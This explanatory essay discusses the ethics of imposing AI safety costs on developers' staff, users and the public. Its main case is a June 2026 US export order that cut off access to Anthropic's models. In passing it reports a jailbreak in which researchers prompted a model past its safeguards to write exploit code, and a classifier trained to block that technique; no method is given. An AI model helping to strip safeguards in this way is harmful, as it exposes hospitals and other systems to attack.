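# Compelling AI developers' staff, users and the public to bear costs for AI safety

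## What does it mean to make people bear costs for AI safety?

Measures that make advanced AI safer usually impose losses on some people. An engineer may have to accept monitoring at work or keep a result unpublished. A customer may lose some privacy or lose the product, and people who have never used an AI system may wait longer for a new drug because a company was more cautious. Many people accept such losses without complaint. The harder questions are who may impose them on people who do not accept them, on what grounds, and how large the losses may be.

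Staff, users and the public would bear these costs for collective AI safety, which means protection from serious harm by AI systems. This protection benefits everyone, including people who contribute nothing to it. A cost is a loss that a person is certain to bear, and a risk is a chance of a loss. A company that stores its customers' conversations for a month to catch attackers imposes both a cost (a month of lost privacy) and a risk (somebody may steal the stored conversations). In June 2026, a US government order imposed costs of this kind on a great many people at once.

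### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic is a frontier developer, one of the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. On 9 June 2026 it released two versions of the same underlying model. Anthropic rated Claude Mythos 5 above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws, and released it to a small group of partners for defensive work. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public with much heavier safeguards.

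Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter. The letter, as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), required Anthropic to get an individual licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". It also threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

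For individuals, "foreign person" means anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. US export rules apply to foreign persons even inside the country. Releasing controlled technology to one in California is a "deemed export" to that person's home country, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. The letter therefore covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, who lost access to the models their company had just built. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, warned that such a control might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the fault that worried the government.

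Anthropic disabled both models for everybody within hours, although the letter did not require it to cut off Americans. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify a user's nationality in real time.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June, a second letter allowed access to Mythos 5 for a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the text quoted by Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. Fable 5 stayed restricted until 30 June, when the department lifted the controls on both models, and the public regained access to it the next day. By then, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively, work with the government on protocols for these and future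 models, and report malicious activity. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if the company did not meet its commitments or circumstances changed.

### Safety, national security or both?

Officials gave more than one reason. Lutnick's letter cited the danger that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models. This is a national-security reason, and the legal powers he invoked also concern national security. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, instead emphasized that a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak (a technique for getting past a model's safeguards), that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that the company had put its consumer product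 "over safety". An official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national-security systems. S&P Global (2026) reported that in July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the order rested on an evaluation of "the risks of the dissemination of the model".

We can sort these reasons by who benefits if the measure works. Keeping a hacking tool from a rival's spies protects one state against another, while keeping it from anyone who might attack a hospital or a power grid serves collective AI safety, because it protects people everywhere. The government seems to have wanted both kinds of protection, so the order counts as both a national security measure and a collective safety measure. Its legal ground was national security, and a suspected failure of safeguards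 prompted it.

The ban fitted neither aim well. Concern about Chinese and Russian military intelligence does not explain why it covered Canadians. Nor does a general concern about misuse justify basing it on nationality, since an American criminal can use a jailbreak as well as a foreign one. Members of Congress asked the department on 18 June for the factual basis of its military-intelligence finding, in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026).

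The facts were also disputed. The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic reran the exploit test on eight other models, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and says that all eight produced the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, though more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position. If the company was right, many people bore a cost for very little gain in safety.

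### Who paid, and who made them pay

Three groups bore costs in this episode, and they stood in different relations to the companies and officials who imposed them.

Anthropic can direct its staff's work. In the month before launch, it moved people from other teams to double the number working on cybersecurity safeguards, and some of them presumably had to drop work they had chosen. The state then bypassed the company and exercised its own power over the foreign staff.

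Users bear costs through the service they receive. Before the order, Anthropic required customers to let it retain their Fable 5 data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks. It acknowledged in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that this policy carried "real costs for us with customers". The order then left users without Fable 5 for nearly three weeks, and one customer, a legal-technology company with employees in Canada, sued to have the order set aside. After the order, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

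The general public had no dealings with Anthropic and got no say. If the government was right about the jailbreak, the release exposed everyone who relies on banks or the power grid to a risk they had not accepted. If the government was wrong, the shutdown put them at risk by taking a tool away from the people who defend those systems. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, stressed this harm in its account of the episode.

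An employer, a service provider and a state can each impose costs for the sake of safety, and the one that orders a measure may not be the one that directly causes the loss. An American user of Fable 5 lost the product because the company withdrew it in response to a government order that did not mention Americans. The company and the government both contributed to that loss, so both would have to give reasons to justify it.

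### Why voluntary restraint falls short

Compulsion would be unnecessary if developers and users reliably volunteered. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) explains why they may not. Careful development takes money and time, and a company may lose the advantage of being first. Some of the benefit goes to people who never buy the product, and companies tend to underinvest in benefits they aren't paid for. The paper calls this a collective action problem, in which companies that would all prefer a safer industry may still fail to produce one.

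In a made-up example, two developers, A and B, each have a model ready and can either test it for two more months or release it now. Testing a model costs its developer 3 units. Each tested model reduces expected damage by 2 units for A, 2 for B and 10 for the rest of the public. Both developers benefit because an accident at one would also hurt the other's business.

| | B tests | B releases now |
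|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A: 1, B: 1, public: 20 | A: −1, B: 2, public: 10 |
| **A releases now** | A: 2, B: −1, public: 10 | A: 0, B: 0, public: 0 |

Each test benefits both developers by 2 and costs the developer who runs it 3. If both developers test, each gains 1 overall. If only A tests, A loses 1 and B gains 2.

If B tests, A gets 1 from testing and 2 from releasing. If B releases, A gets −1 from testing and 0 from releasing. Whatever B does, A does better by releasing, and the same is true for B. Both therefore release and get 0, although each would prefer that both test. The public, which has no part in either decision, goes without 20 units of protection.

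Suppose a government imposes a fine of 2 on any developer that releases without testing. A developer that releases now gets 0 if the other developer tests and −2 if it does not, while a developer that tests gets 1 or −1 in the same two cases. Both therefore test, neither is fined, and each is better off than when it was free to choose. This is the best argument for compulsion in this field, because it rests on the interests of the companies being compelled.

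The penalty works only if it applies to both A and B. An order that forces A alone to test leaves A at −1 and B at 2, and gives the public half the protection. The June order was similarly one-sided. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities. Anthropic's later plea for rules that apply equally to all frontier developers was self-interested, but also correct on this point. Countries face the same problem with each other. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that Scott Kupor, vice chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Force, argued in October that slowing American development would not stop adversaries from advancing.

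If testing cost less than 2, each developer would test out of self-interest and there would be no problem. Askell and colleagues allow that the advantage of being first may be weak or absent, which would lower the cost of taking care. They name five conditions that favour cooperation: trust between developers, a large shared gain from mutual care, a small loss for a company that takes care when others don't, a small gain for one that skips care when others take it, and a large shared loss if nobody takes care. For instance, if the payoff from releasing alone were below 1, A would test as long as it trusted B to test, and inspections that gave A grounds for trust might make a fine unnecessary. But if both releasing gave each developer −2, A would rather test alone (−1) than release alongside B, yet would still prefer to leave the testing to B, so the shared danger would not by itself determine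 who bears the cost of averting it.

Users are in the same position as A and B, but there are more of them. A user who lets a company keep her conversations for 30 days adds almost nothing to her own protection, because nearly all of it comes from other people's records. So she does best if everyone else agrees and she refuses.

### Requests, bargains, conditions and compulsion

A fine is a form of compulsion, and there are gentler ways to get people to bear a cost. The differences are important enough to give each method its own name.

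- **A request** leaves the other side free to refuse. In June the government asked OpenAI, another frontier developer, to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners for a time. OpenAI agreed, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, grumbled in public about the process.
- **A paid bargain** offers something in return. A developer that gave customers a discount for letting it store their conversations for safety research would be striking one.
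- **A condition of a job or service** attaches the cost to something the person wants. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule is a condition: no retention, no Fable 5.
- **Compulsion** makes someone bear a cost by law, force or a penalty they cannot reasonably avoid. Lutnick's letter was compulsion.

Which of these a demand amounts to often depends on how easily a person can escape it by leaving the job, the service or the country. A customer who disliked the retention rule in June could use another model, so the rule put little pressure on her. If every frontier developer adopted the rule and her work depended on such models, the same contract term would come close to compulsion. Similarly, a term that is a condition for an engineer who can easily find an equivalent job nearby is something harsher for a colleague whose right to live in the country depends on this job. The June order applied to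 one company, so its foreign staff still had the option of moving to a competitor. Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) reports that officials had earlier floated barring foreign employees at all US labs from frontier models. That would have removed the option (the article recommends vetting individuals instead).

Threats can also turn a request into compulsion. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they stay out of the voluntary scheme for showing models to the government before release. In October Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, vowed to use export controls on AI companies that do not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*. A company may still agree freely after hearing such threats, but its agreement is weak evidence that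 it did.

The fine in the two-developer example works because neither developer can escape it. If people can easily leave a safety measure, it will tend to lose those whose restraint matters most. The demands that best solve the collective problem are therefore often the hardest to escape, and these need the strongest justification. Whether a person can reasonably be expected to give up a career to avoid a demand is a moral judgement, so economics alone can't settle which burdens are bearable.

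### Duty, enforcement and authority

The people arguing about the June order were often answering different questions. These include whether a person or company has a duty to bear the cost, whether that duty is enforceable, meaning that others may rightly force its performance, and who may enforce it. Many duties are not enforceable. Most people think they owe gratitude to a friend who has helped them, for example, but hardly anyone thinks the friend may extract it by force.

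Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was too narrow and minor to give it a duty to withdraw Fable 5, but did not deny that such duties could be enforceable. It wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process that is statutory, transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts", and complained that the letter did not follow such a process. Sacks and Anthropic therefore disagreed about the duty and the procedure, but agreed about enforcement in principle more than either acknowledged.

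Most of the legal criticism concerned the department's authority to issue the letter. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department had held in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software, without any transfer of technology, is not an export, and that a bill then before Congress would have granted the power the letter seemed to assume. Kessler acknowledged that no interagency review had preceded the letter and said none was necessary. Later rules have not settled the question. In November, Kessler's bureau issued a regulation (BIS, 2026) that deals with remote access to advanced chips and servers and removes an earlier control on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Tucker's *The government's AI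 guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the government has also been building a review process for new models, and that many details of the process remain confidential.

Whether the department had the legal authority to make its demand is a separate question from whether Anthropic had a duty to do what it demanded. The department could have exceeded its powers while demanding something Anthropic should have done unasked, or acted lawfully while demanding something Anthropic had no duty to do. A duty on the company also does not automatically extend to other people, such as its staff. If Anthropic ought to have withdrawn Fable 5, it would still take a separate argument to show that a Canadian engineer on its staff should lose the use of the model while an American colleague might keep it.

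## On what grounds can anyone be forced to bear a cost for other people's safety?

That separate argument would need a ground, meaning some fact about the engineer, her duties or the danger that makes it right to impose the loss on her. Philosophers have developed most of the possible grounds by thinking about self-defence and war, where the loss is usually somebody's life. Applying their arguments elsewhere requires care, because interrupting a career needs far less justification than killing someone.

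In a made-up case, a researcher is developing a cheap way to strip the safeguards out of AI models. Her work is lawful, she takes the usual precautions, and she hopes the results will help companies build better safeguards. Specialists think there is a one in ten chance that the method will leak and criminals will use it to attack hospitals, killing 200 people. A new rule forbids such work for two years. The researcher loses a project she has spent three years on, and probably a promotion, and she objects.

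McMahan (2012), in *Individual Liability in War*, classifies justifications for harming someone by the status of the victim's right not to be harmed. She may have forfeited the right through her own conduct, which makes her liable, or waived it by consenting. She may still have the right, but others may override it as the lesser evil because the alternative is so much worse. Or she may never have had the right, because she has an enforceable duty to bear the harm. The principle of fairness describes one way of acquiring such a duty. McMahan also mentions a permission, which some writers defend, to put one's own survival ahead of a stranger's. This permission does little to justify compulsion by a government, because a government is not protecting its own life.

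### Responsibility for a threat

A man who attacks somebody with a knife can't complain if his victim hurts him in stopping the attack. McMahan's *Killing in War* (2009) contains the best-known theory of why. Tadros's *Duty and Liability* (2012) summarizes it as holding that a person is liable to be killed only if he is responsible for a threat of wrongful harm to someone, and killing him is both necessary to avert the threat and proportionate to it. Killing a man to stop him from unjustly bruising someone would be disproportionate. The theory also applies to burdens less severe than death, but a smaller threat is enough to make those proportionate.

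McMahan extends liability to people who have done nothing blameworthy. In his example, a driver who maintains her car well and always drives carefully loses control of it, and it veers towards a pedestrian who can save himself only by killing her. McMahan thinks she is liable to be killed because she chose to drive, knowing that driving carries a tiny risk of killing someone. Either she or the pedestrian has to suffer, and he thinks it fairer that she bear the harm, since only she could have prevented the situation, by leaving the car at home. In an example of Judith Thomson's, a homeowner flips his hall switch as he does every evening, and because of a freak wiring fault this is about to send a lethal flash through the house next door. On McMahan's account he isn't liable, because he had no reason to suspect any danger.

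The researcher seems much more like the driver than the homeowner, because she knows what her method does and any colleague could tell her how criminals might use it. If a driver can be liable to lose her life even though she was careful, a careful researcher can presumably be liable to lose a project.

Burri (2020), in *Morally Permissible Risk Imposition and Liability to Defensive Harm*, disputes the premise. She agrees that the driver and the homeowner differ, and explains the difference well: people may drive only if they observe duties of care, such as getting trained and staying sober, while using a light switch carries no such duties. But she denies that this is enough to make the driver liable. Suppose walking is painful for the driver because of a disability, while the pedestrian loves walking and doesn't want a car. He gives up nothing by not driving, whereas she would have had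 to walk in pain. Or suppose that everybody in town drives equally often. Then the pedestrian takes the same gamble on other evenings, and the driver differs from him only in her bad luck. A society could even decide that pedestrians must bear the harm from accidents that careful drivers cause, provided that it gave everyone fair options and told them the rule. We can't work out which rule to adopt from the belief that people should answer for their choices.

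Burri concludes that a lawful and careful risk-taker becomes liable on grounds of responsibility only if five conditions hold. People must have equal opportunities, and the risky activity must be reasonably avoidable. Everyone must know in advance that whoever takes the risk will bear the harm. There must be independent moral reasons for making the risk-taker bear it. People must also differ in the risks they take, so that the risks are not simply mutual. She thinks these conditions generally do not hold in the real world, for driving or for other permissible risks.

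Several of them fit the researcher better than the driver. Few people do her kind of work, so she exposes others to a danger that they don't expose her to. She can move to another topic without ruin. A rule published before she started would have told her what she could be liable for, but one introduced three years into her work would not. Equality of opportunity doesn't exist for her or anyone else. Burri allows that independent reasons, such as the general welfare, can still justify putting the burden on risk-takers in an unequal society, but then the justification no longer rests on the person's responsibility. Lawful, careful work is therefore a weak basis for liability.

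Burri suggests that culpability is a better ground for liability. In just and unjust societies alike, a culpable person had an alternative that she could and should have taken. Oliver (2018), in *Liability and Culpability*, also grounds liability in culpable choices, and goes further by arguing that someone can be liable to harm that averts a threat she did not cause. If a colleague shows the researcher that her files are leaking and she carries on, she has little reason to complain when somebody stops her. But a second researcher who has secured her files and heeded every warning may have lost no rights. The rule stops both researchers, so it needs another justification for stopping the careful one.

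Another reason for caution about liability is that the researcher poses only an indirect threat, since criminals would have to use the method before anyone came to harm. Helen Frowe, whose theory *Material contribution, responsibility, and liability* examines, distinguishes direct threats from indirect ones. Someone who pushes a heavy cart down a hill at a victim poses a direct threat, because nobody else's choice comes between the push and the injury. Someone who sits down on the victim's only escape path poses an indirect threat, and on Frowe's view he need not bear as much cost to avoid doing so. The same reasoning should lower the cost that others may impose on the researcher by appeal to liability alone.

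### Duties that others may enforce

People can have a duty to make a sacrifice even if they have done nothing wrong. Tadros starts from taxation. In 2010 Britain introduced a 50% income tax rate for people earning more than £150,000 a year. Nobody thought that these people had committed an offence, or that someone who came into the money unexpectedly should be exempt. If the tax is just, they have an enforceable duty to pay it, and so have no right to keep the money.

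He then applies the same reasoning to bodily harm. A child is drowning in a pond and only one man can save it. Tadros stipulates that the man must attempt the rescue if he would lose a finger, but not if he would lose a foot. If he refuses, others may threaten him, or throw him in if that would let the child clamber out. Now suppose he is paralysed, so someone would have to push him. He ought to agree to the push, and his refusal would not make it wrong. Finally, suppose he is unconscious. Tadros thinks it is still permissible to push him in, as long as the harm to him is no greater than he would have had a duty to accept if awake. An unconscious man hasn't refused or done anything, so he can't have forfeited a right. The best explanation of why he may be pushed is that he had no right to keep his finger if the child would die as a result.

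McMahan accepts that Tadros has found a separate justification for harming people. They disagree about whether to call it liability, and McMahan's narrower use of the word is clearer because it separates losing a right from owing a sacrifice. He also thinks that a duty alone seldom justifies the harm. For example, others may force a conscript to report for service only once he resists, and by resisting he makes himself liable, sometimes to more harm than the duty itself involved. Oliver's criticism is more fundamental. He thinks that duties and liabilities tend to match because the same moral considerations support both, not because the duty generates the liability.

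The researcher can act before philosophers settle this. On McMahan's view, if she has a duty to stop, others should give her the chance to do so voluntarily. A rule backed by a penalty does this fairly well, because the penalty falls only on those who disobey.

Tadros adds that a duty to bear a cost is a duty to bear it for a particular purpose, so someone who must pay tax for hospitals may have no duty to pay it for an unjust war. Similarly, a duty to halt dangerous work for the sake of patients would not oblige the researcher to halt it for the sake of a competitor's market share. An official who invokes safety while pursuing another aim therefore can't use her duty to patients to justify forcing her to stop.

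Not everyone would accept that the researcher has this duty. Robert Nozick held that the state may forbid people to harm others but may not force them to help. Lichtenberg (2010), in *Negative Duties, Positive Duties, and the "New Harms"*, suspects that this disagreement is basic and that no proof will resolve it. Tadros's pond is about the best reply to Nozick, because most people will find it hard to believe that onlookers must respect the man's refusal while the child drowns. The rule for the researcher is easier to defend since it only forbids her to endanger others and doesn't require her to rescue anyone. Even so, preventing harm doesn't always justify coercion. Johnson, Ndlovu and colleagues (2024), in *Coercive public health policies need context-specific ethical justifications*, point out that John Stuart Mill treated harm to others as a necessary condition for coercion, and that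 readers often mistake it for a sufficient one. Joel Feinberg's later version also requires that the harm be substantial and that no equally effective method would do less damage to other values.

When a rule requires people who threaten nobody to help others, its defenders usually appeal to the duty of easy rescue. Quarantine is the most developed example. During the Ebola outbreak of 2014 and 2015, Sierra Leone quarantined the village of Sella Kafta for three weeks after one woman died of the disease. Soldiers and police kept about 1,000 people from moving even between houses, although many were presumably healthy. Giubilini, Douglas and colleagues (2017), in *Quarantine, isolation and the duty of easy rescue in public health*, accept that the expected benefits might justify such a measure. But they argue that a state should act on the strongest justification available, and that its case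 is stronger when the people it compels already have a moral duty to comply. Since a single carrier can cause grave harm, staying put may be such a duty if the cost is small.

Quarantine often placed a heavy burden on families in West Africa. Many received no food supplies, and some had no guaranteed access to water. Peter Singer's version of the duty would still bind them, because it requires any sacrifice that is not of comparable moral importance to the harm prevented. Giubilini and colleagues rely on a more modest duty, which applies where the burden is small and the benefit to others is large. They conclude that the state must make quarantine an easy rescue by supplying what people need while they are confined. A government would be doing much the same if it paid for the researcher to move to a safer project.

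Critics say that writers on ethics stretch the duty of easy rescue too far. *Addressing Incidental Findings in Neuroimaging Studies* quotes Jeremy Bentham's examples, including a woman whose head-dress catches fire while a man with water at hand stands and laughs. The danger is obvious, the remedy is certain and the rescuer is on the spot. The paper denies that the duty is useful for deciding what to do about abnormalities found by chance in large brain-scanning studies. *In Defence of informed consent for health record research* opposes a similar attempt to use the duty to bypass patients' consent to the use of their records, and notes that Singer's version ignores distance and personal ties and extends to charitable giving. These criticisms count against loose uses of the duty more than against the duty itself. The further a case is from the burning head-dress, the more evidence we should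 want that the sacrifice will rescue anybody. A vague fear about "advanced AI" would not be enough, but specialists have given such evidence about the researcher.

### Fair shares of a common burden

H. L. A. Hart argued in 1955 that when people restrict their own liberty under common rules, they have a right to similar restraint from those who have benefited. John Rawls developed this into a duty of fair play, under which anyone who accepts the benefits of a just cooperative scheme must do her share when her turn comes. A free rider takes advantage of other people's sacrifices, even if she does no measurable damage. If every other laboratory has stopped this line of work and the researcher's own hospital is safer as a result, she would be free riding by carrying on.

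In 1974 Nozick replied with the example of a neighbourhood that sets up a public address system and assigns each resident one day a year to play records and tell amusing stories to the rest. He thought you would have no duty to give up your day when it came, even if you had enjoyed listening at your window. Otherwise, people could put you in debt by throwing books into your house and sending a bill.

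Rawls's version partly answers the objection because it binds only people who accept the benefits, and having a book land in your hallway is not acceptance. But collective AI safety protects people whether they accept it or not, so a principle that requires acceptance would bind hardly anyone. George Klosko argues that receiving the benefit is enough when a good, such as national defence or public order, is so indispensable to a decent life that we can presume everyone wants it. The benefit must also be worth its cost to the person who must contribute, and the scheme must share benefits and burdens fairly. Protection from attacks that shut hospitals very plausibly counts as indispensable, unlike amusing stories.

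If people need protection badly enough, perhaps we have a duty to protect one another regardless of who benefits. Tadros offers a way to keep this duty while still taking the benefit into account. Suppose that a scheme costs the researcher 5 units and that everyone's participation, including her own, brings her 4. Her net cost is 1. A duty to help others that was too weak to require 5 may be strong enough to require 1. The benefit makes her sacrifice smaller without creating the kind of debt that Nozick objected to.

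Tadros tests the idea on a much heavier burden. A tiger is chasing five people and will kill them all unless one stops to fight it. They draw lots fairly and Bertha loses. Tadros thinks she must stop, and the others may throw her to the tiger if she won't, even if she never agreed to the lottery. She would have died without the lottery, so it leaves her no worse off. Tadros defends some conscription in this way but concedes that few conscripts face certain death without an army. He finds it more controversial to say that a person may be conscripted merely because, before anyone knows who will serve, the scheme lowers her chance of dying.

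AI measures nearly always need this more controversial version, since most people would not be harmed without them. Fairness also requires a scheme that actually exists. If the rule stops the researcher while her competitors carry on, she hasn't benefited from anyone else's restraint and owes none in return. Fairness can't justify the one-sided fine in the two-developer example, for the same reason that the fine fails as an incentive. The researcher also has no benefit to repay if the rule protects nobody, which was in effect Anthropic's complaint about the June order.

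### Consent, spoken and unspoken

Consent justifies burdens that no duty could require, even if the person has done nothing wrong and the stakes are low. A boxer can't complain of an ordinary punch, because he has waived his right against it. If a researcher signed a contract that lets her employer halt dangerous projects, the employer may hold her to it when she changes her mind. Consent is also part of what binds soldiers who enlist.

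An employee's consent can justify a burden only if the contract she signed covers it. A clause about halting projects doesn't cover handing over her private messages, and a clause that nobody explained to her may cover very little. She must also have been able to say no, which is doubtful if refusing would have meant losing her right to live in the country. These limits are reasons to write better contracts and improve people's alternatives, but they don't show that consent can never justify a burden.

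Few citizens have signed a contract with their government, so defenders of government authority have argued that people consent through their conduct. John Locke held that anyone who owns land in a country, or merely travels on its roads, tacitly consents to its laws. David Hume compared this to telling a man who was carried onto a ship asleep that he consents to the captain's rule by staying on board, when he can leave only by jumping into the ocean. Hume's objection is very hard to answer for whole countries, but people do sometimes consent tacitly. In an example from A. John Simmons, the chair of a board announces a compulsory meeting on Tuesday and asks whether anyone objects. Silence counts as agreement because everybody knows what it means and speaking up would do them little harm. A researcher who says nothing when her team adopts a rule about stopping dangerous work may be bound in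 the same way, but she does not agree to such a rule merely by living under a government that adopts it.

Officials sometimes argue that people would agree if they understood the danger. Tadros doubts that such hypothetical consent matters much. Suppose the unconscious man by the pond is known for his heroism and would gladly give up a foot to save the child. Tadros thinks that others probably still may not take the foot, because the man has no duty to give it up and hasn't actually offered, but that they may take a finger even if he would have refused. In both cases, what they may take depends on the man's duty, so guesses about what the researcher would accept add little to an argument about what she owes.

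### Choosing the lesser evil

Sometimes the person who must bear the cost has done nothing, owes nothing and agreed to nothing. In *Justifying Harm*, Rodin (2011) describes a man who rushes to save an infant at the edge of a precipice and knocks down an innocent bystander, bruising his ribs. The rescuer acts rightly, because letting the infant fall would be much worse, but he still infringes the bystander's right and owes him an apology or some compensation. He would owe neither to a villain he injured to stop a murder.

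The two kinds of justification also differ in whether harms are added up. If fifty villains attack one victim, the defender may kill all fifty, because each is liable. A lesser-evil justification requires adding up the harms on both sides, including side effects. If the man with bruised ribs is a surgeon who can't operate the next day, the harm to his patients counts. In the researcher's case, losing the better safeguards her work might have produced counts too. Her delayed promotion is a very small harm compared with 20 expected deaths (a one in ten chance of losing 200 people), so the rule is justified as a lesser evil unless those safeguards would have saved nearly as many lives.

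But if a large enough number of expected deaths can justify overriding someone's rights, anyone who can imagine a catastrophe could override anyone's rights. Someone might claim that an unrelated project has a one in a million chance of killing all eight billion people. That comes to 8,000 expected deaths, 400 times as many as from the researcher's method, and the claimant may have no evidence for the one in a million.

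Several restrictions limit the argument. McMahan requires the alternative to overriding a right to be *far* worse, judged impartially. Frowe would not let a person impose more than a moderate burden on a bystander to save himself or one other innocent person, even from very serious harm. Giubilini and colleagues require that the harm be severe, that no less restrictive measure be available, and that the burden be proportionate to the threat. They would not quarantine people for viral gastroenteritis even if it were the cheapest way to stop the spread. Johnson and colleagues add a common view that avoiding harm matters more than producing benefits, which makes it harder to justify forcing sacrifices on people merely to improve everyone's lives. None of these restrictions covers a probability that nobody can estimate. Whoever wants to override the right should bear the burden of proof, and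 an unsupported figure should count as no evidence.

Whether the researcher has forfeited her right or had it overridden also affects what she may do about the rule. Someone who is fully liable to a harm has no justification for defending herself against it. McMahan leaves open the possibility that a person may defend herself against harm that others inflict on her as the lesser evil. It would be odd to conclude that the researcher may sabotage the rule, but she does nothing wrong by contesting it and asking what the people it protects owe her.

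### A user and a bystander in the researcher's place

The user writes ordinary software with an AI model. A rule makes the developer keep everybody's conversations, including hers, for a month so that investigators can find people who try to strip the model's safeguards. The bystander is a shopkeeper who has never used an AI system. Criminals are attacking the local hospital with a model stripped of its safeguards, and the authorities shut down his town's internet for three days while engineers contain the attack. He loses three days' takings.

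An honest user has almost no liability, even though her subscription may have helped to pay for the dangerous model. An example from Tadros could be used to argue that she has more. A man gives money for twenty years to a charity that turns out to be a front for a criminal gang. Tadros thinks this donor has a stronger duty than a stranger to stop the gang's next killing, although he had no way of knowing about the gang. McMahan rejects a similar argument about civilians whose ordinary work strengthens a state that later fights an unjust war. Nearly every worker contributes to some state's power, and through trade the duty would spread to much of the world. McMahan's position is more convincing for users, because paying for a popular product is about as ordinary as going to work. This reasoning doesn't cover a user who tries to remove the model's safeguards herself.

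The argument from easy rescue is also weaker here. A month's records may be only a small burden on the user, but her own records will almost certainly rescue nobody. Lichtenberg describes "New Harms", such as damage to the climate, which no individual's act causes and to which each act contributes at most a little. Protection through pooled records has the same structure. A villager in Sella Kafta, by contrast, could start an outbreak alone. The argument from fairness fits pooled records better, because it requires the user only to do what others are doing for her. She can also consent, provided that she could have used another model instead.

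The shopkeeper created no threat and so seems not to be liable. Frowe argues that bystanders can never be liable, and that harming them can be justified only as a lesser evil. *Material contribution, responsibility, and liability* argues for an exception. Abel stands on a hillside, sees a cart rolling towards a woman and knows that pressing a button beside him would raise a fence to protect her. If he does nothing, he shares responsibility for the threat continuing and may become liable. A shopkeeper who could end the attack by unplugging a router, and refuses for no good reason, would be in Abel's position, though most shopkeepers have no such way to stop an attack.

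The shopkeeper may still have a duty to put up with the shutdown. Giving up three days' takings to keep a hospital running could count as an easy rescue for a prosperous shop, but as something much harsher for one close to bankruptcy. Fairness gives the duty some support if other towns would have to accept the same treatment, since he benefits from their readiness to do so. Consent supports it only if Locke was right that using a country's roads counts as consenting to its government. If the loss is heavy, only the lesser-evil justification is left, and the shopkeeper has the same claim on those he protected as the man with the bruised ribs.

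| Ground | Researcher | User | Bystander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral liability | Strong if she ignores warnings, doubtful if she is careful | Only if she misuses the model | None, unless he refuses to stop a harm he could easily stop |
| Enforceable duty | Strong, if her work exposes others to serious harm | Weak, since her records alone rescue nobody | Good while the loss is small |
| Fairness | Good if competitors must stop too | Good if everyone's records count equally | Some, if the protection is indispensable and others bear the same burden |
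| Consent | Good if her contract covers the demand | Depends on her alternatives | None |
| Lesser evil | Available if the danger is grave and well supported | Available only if keeping the records prevents grave harm | The main ground for heavy losses, and it leaves a claim to redress |

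## How much can be demanded, and is compensation owed?

Whatever justifies a burden, its size has to be proportionate to the danger, and the people who bear it may have a claim to compensation from the people it protects. A shopkeeper who ought to accept three days' lost takings, for example, may have no duty to accept bankruptcy. Public health officials are familiar with both problems because they sometimes confine people who have done nothing wrong.

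### Proportionality and necessity

Ross Upshur, a Canadian doctor and ethicist, proposed four principles for public health measures in 2002. NCCHPP's *Adapted Summary of a Public Health Ethics Framework* (2016), from a Canadian public health centre, sets them out. Under the harm principle, officials may restrict people's liberty only to prevent harm to others. Under the principle of least restrictive means, they must try education and discussion before they prohibit activities or confine people, and they must not discriminate. Reciprocity obliges society to help people carry out the duties it imposes on them and to compensate them for burdens. Transparency requires that everyone with a legitimate stake take part in the decision.

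The export order of June 2026 did poorly by these standards. It singled people out by nationality and took effect before the foreign staff it covered could comment.

*Necessity and least infringement conditions in public health ethics* (Allen and Selgelid, 2017) examines a framework by James Childress and colleagues. Unlike Upshur's list, the framework has a separate test for whether a burden is too heavy for what it achieves. This proportionality condition requires that a measure's probable benefits outweigh whatever it infringes, including liberty, privacy and fairness. The framework also requires that a measure be necessary. Allen and Selgelid argue that a measure meets this condition if no equally effective alternative is less morally objectionable. For example, officials should pay tuberculosis patients to finish their treatment if that works as well as locking them up. People often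 misread the condition as requiring that officials have no other option, a test that almost every measure would fail.

The necessity condition does not determine which measure to choose when the harsher one also works better. Officials also cannot rely on the type of measure to judge which is milder. Allen and Selgelid point out that a 1,000,000% tax on sugary drinks is in effect a ban. Similarly, a licence fee that only the richest AI companies can afford is in effect a ban for all the others.

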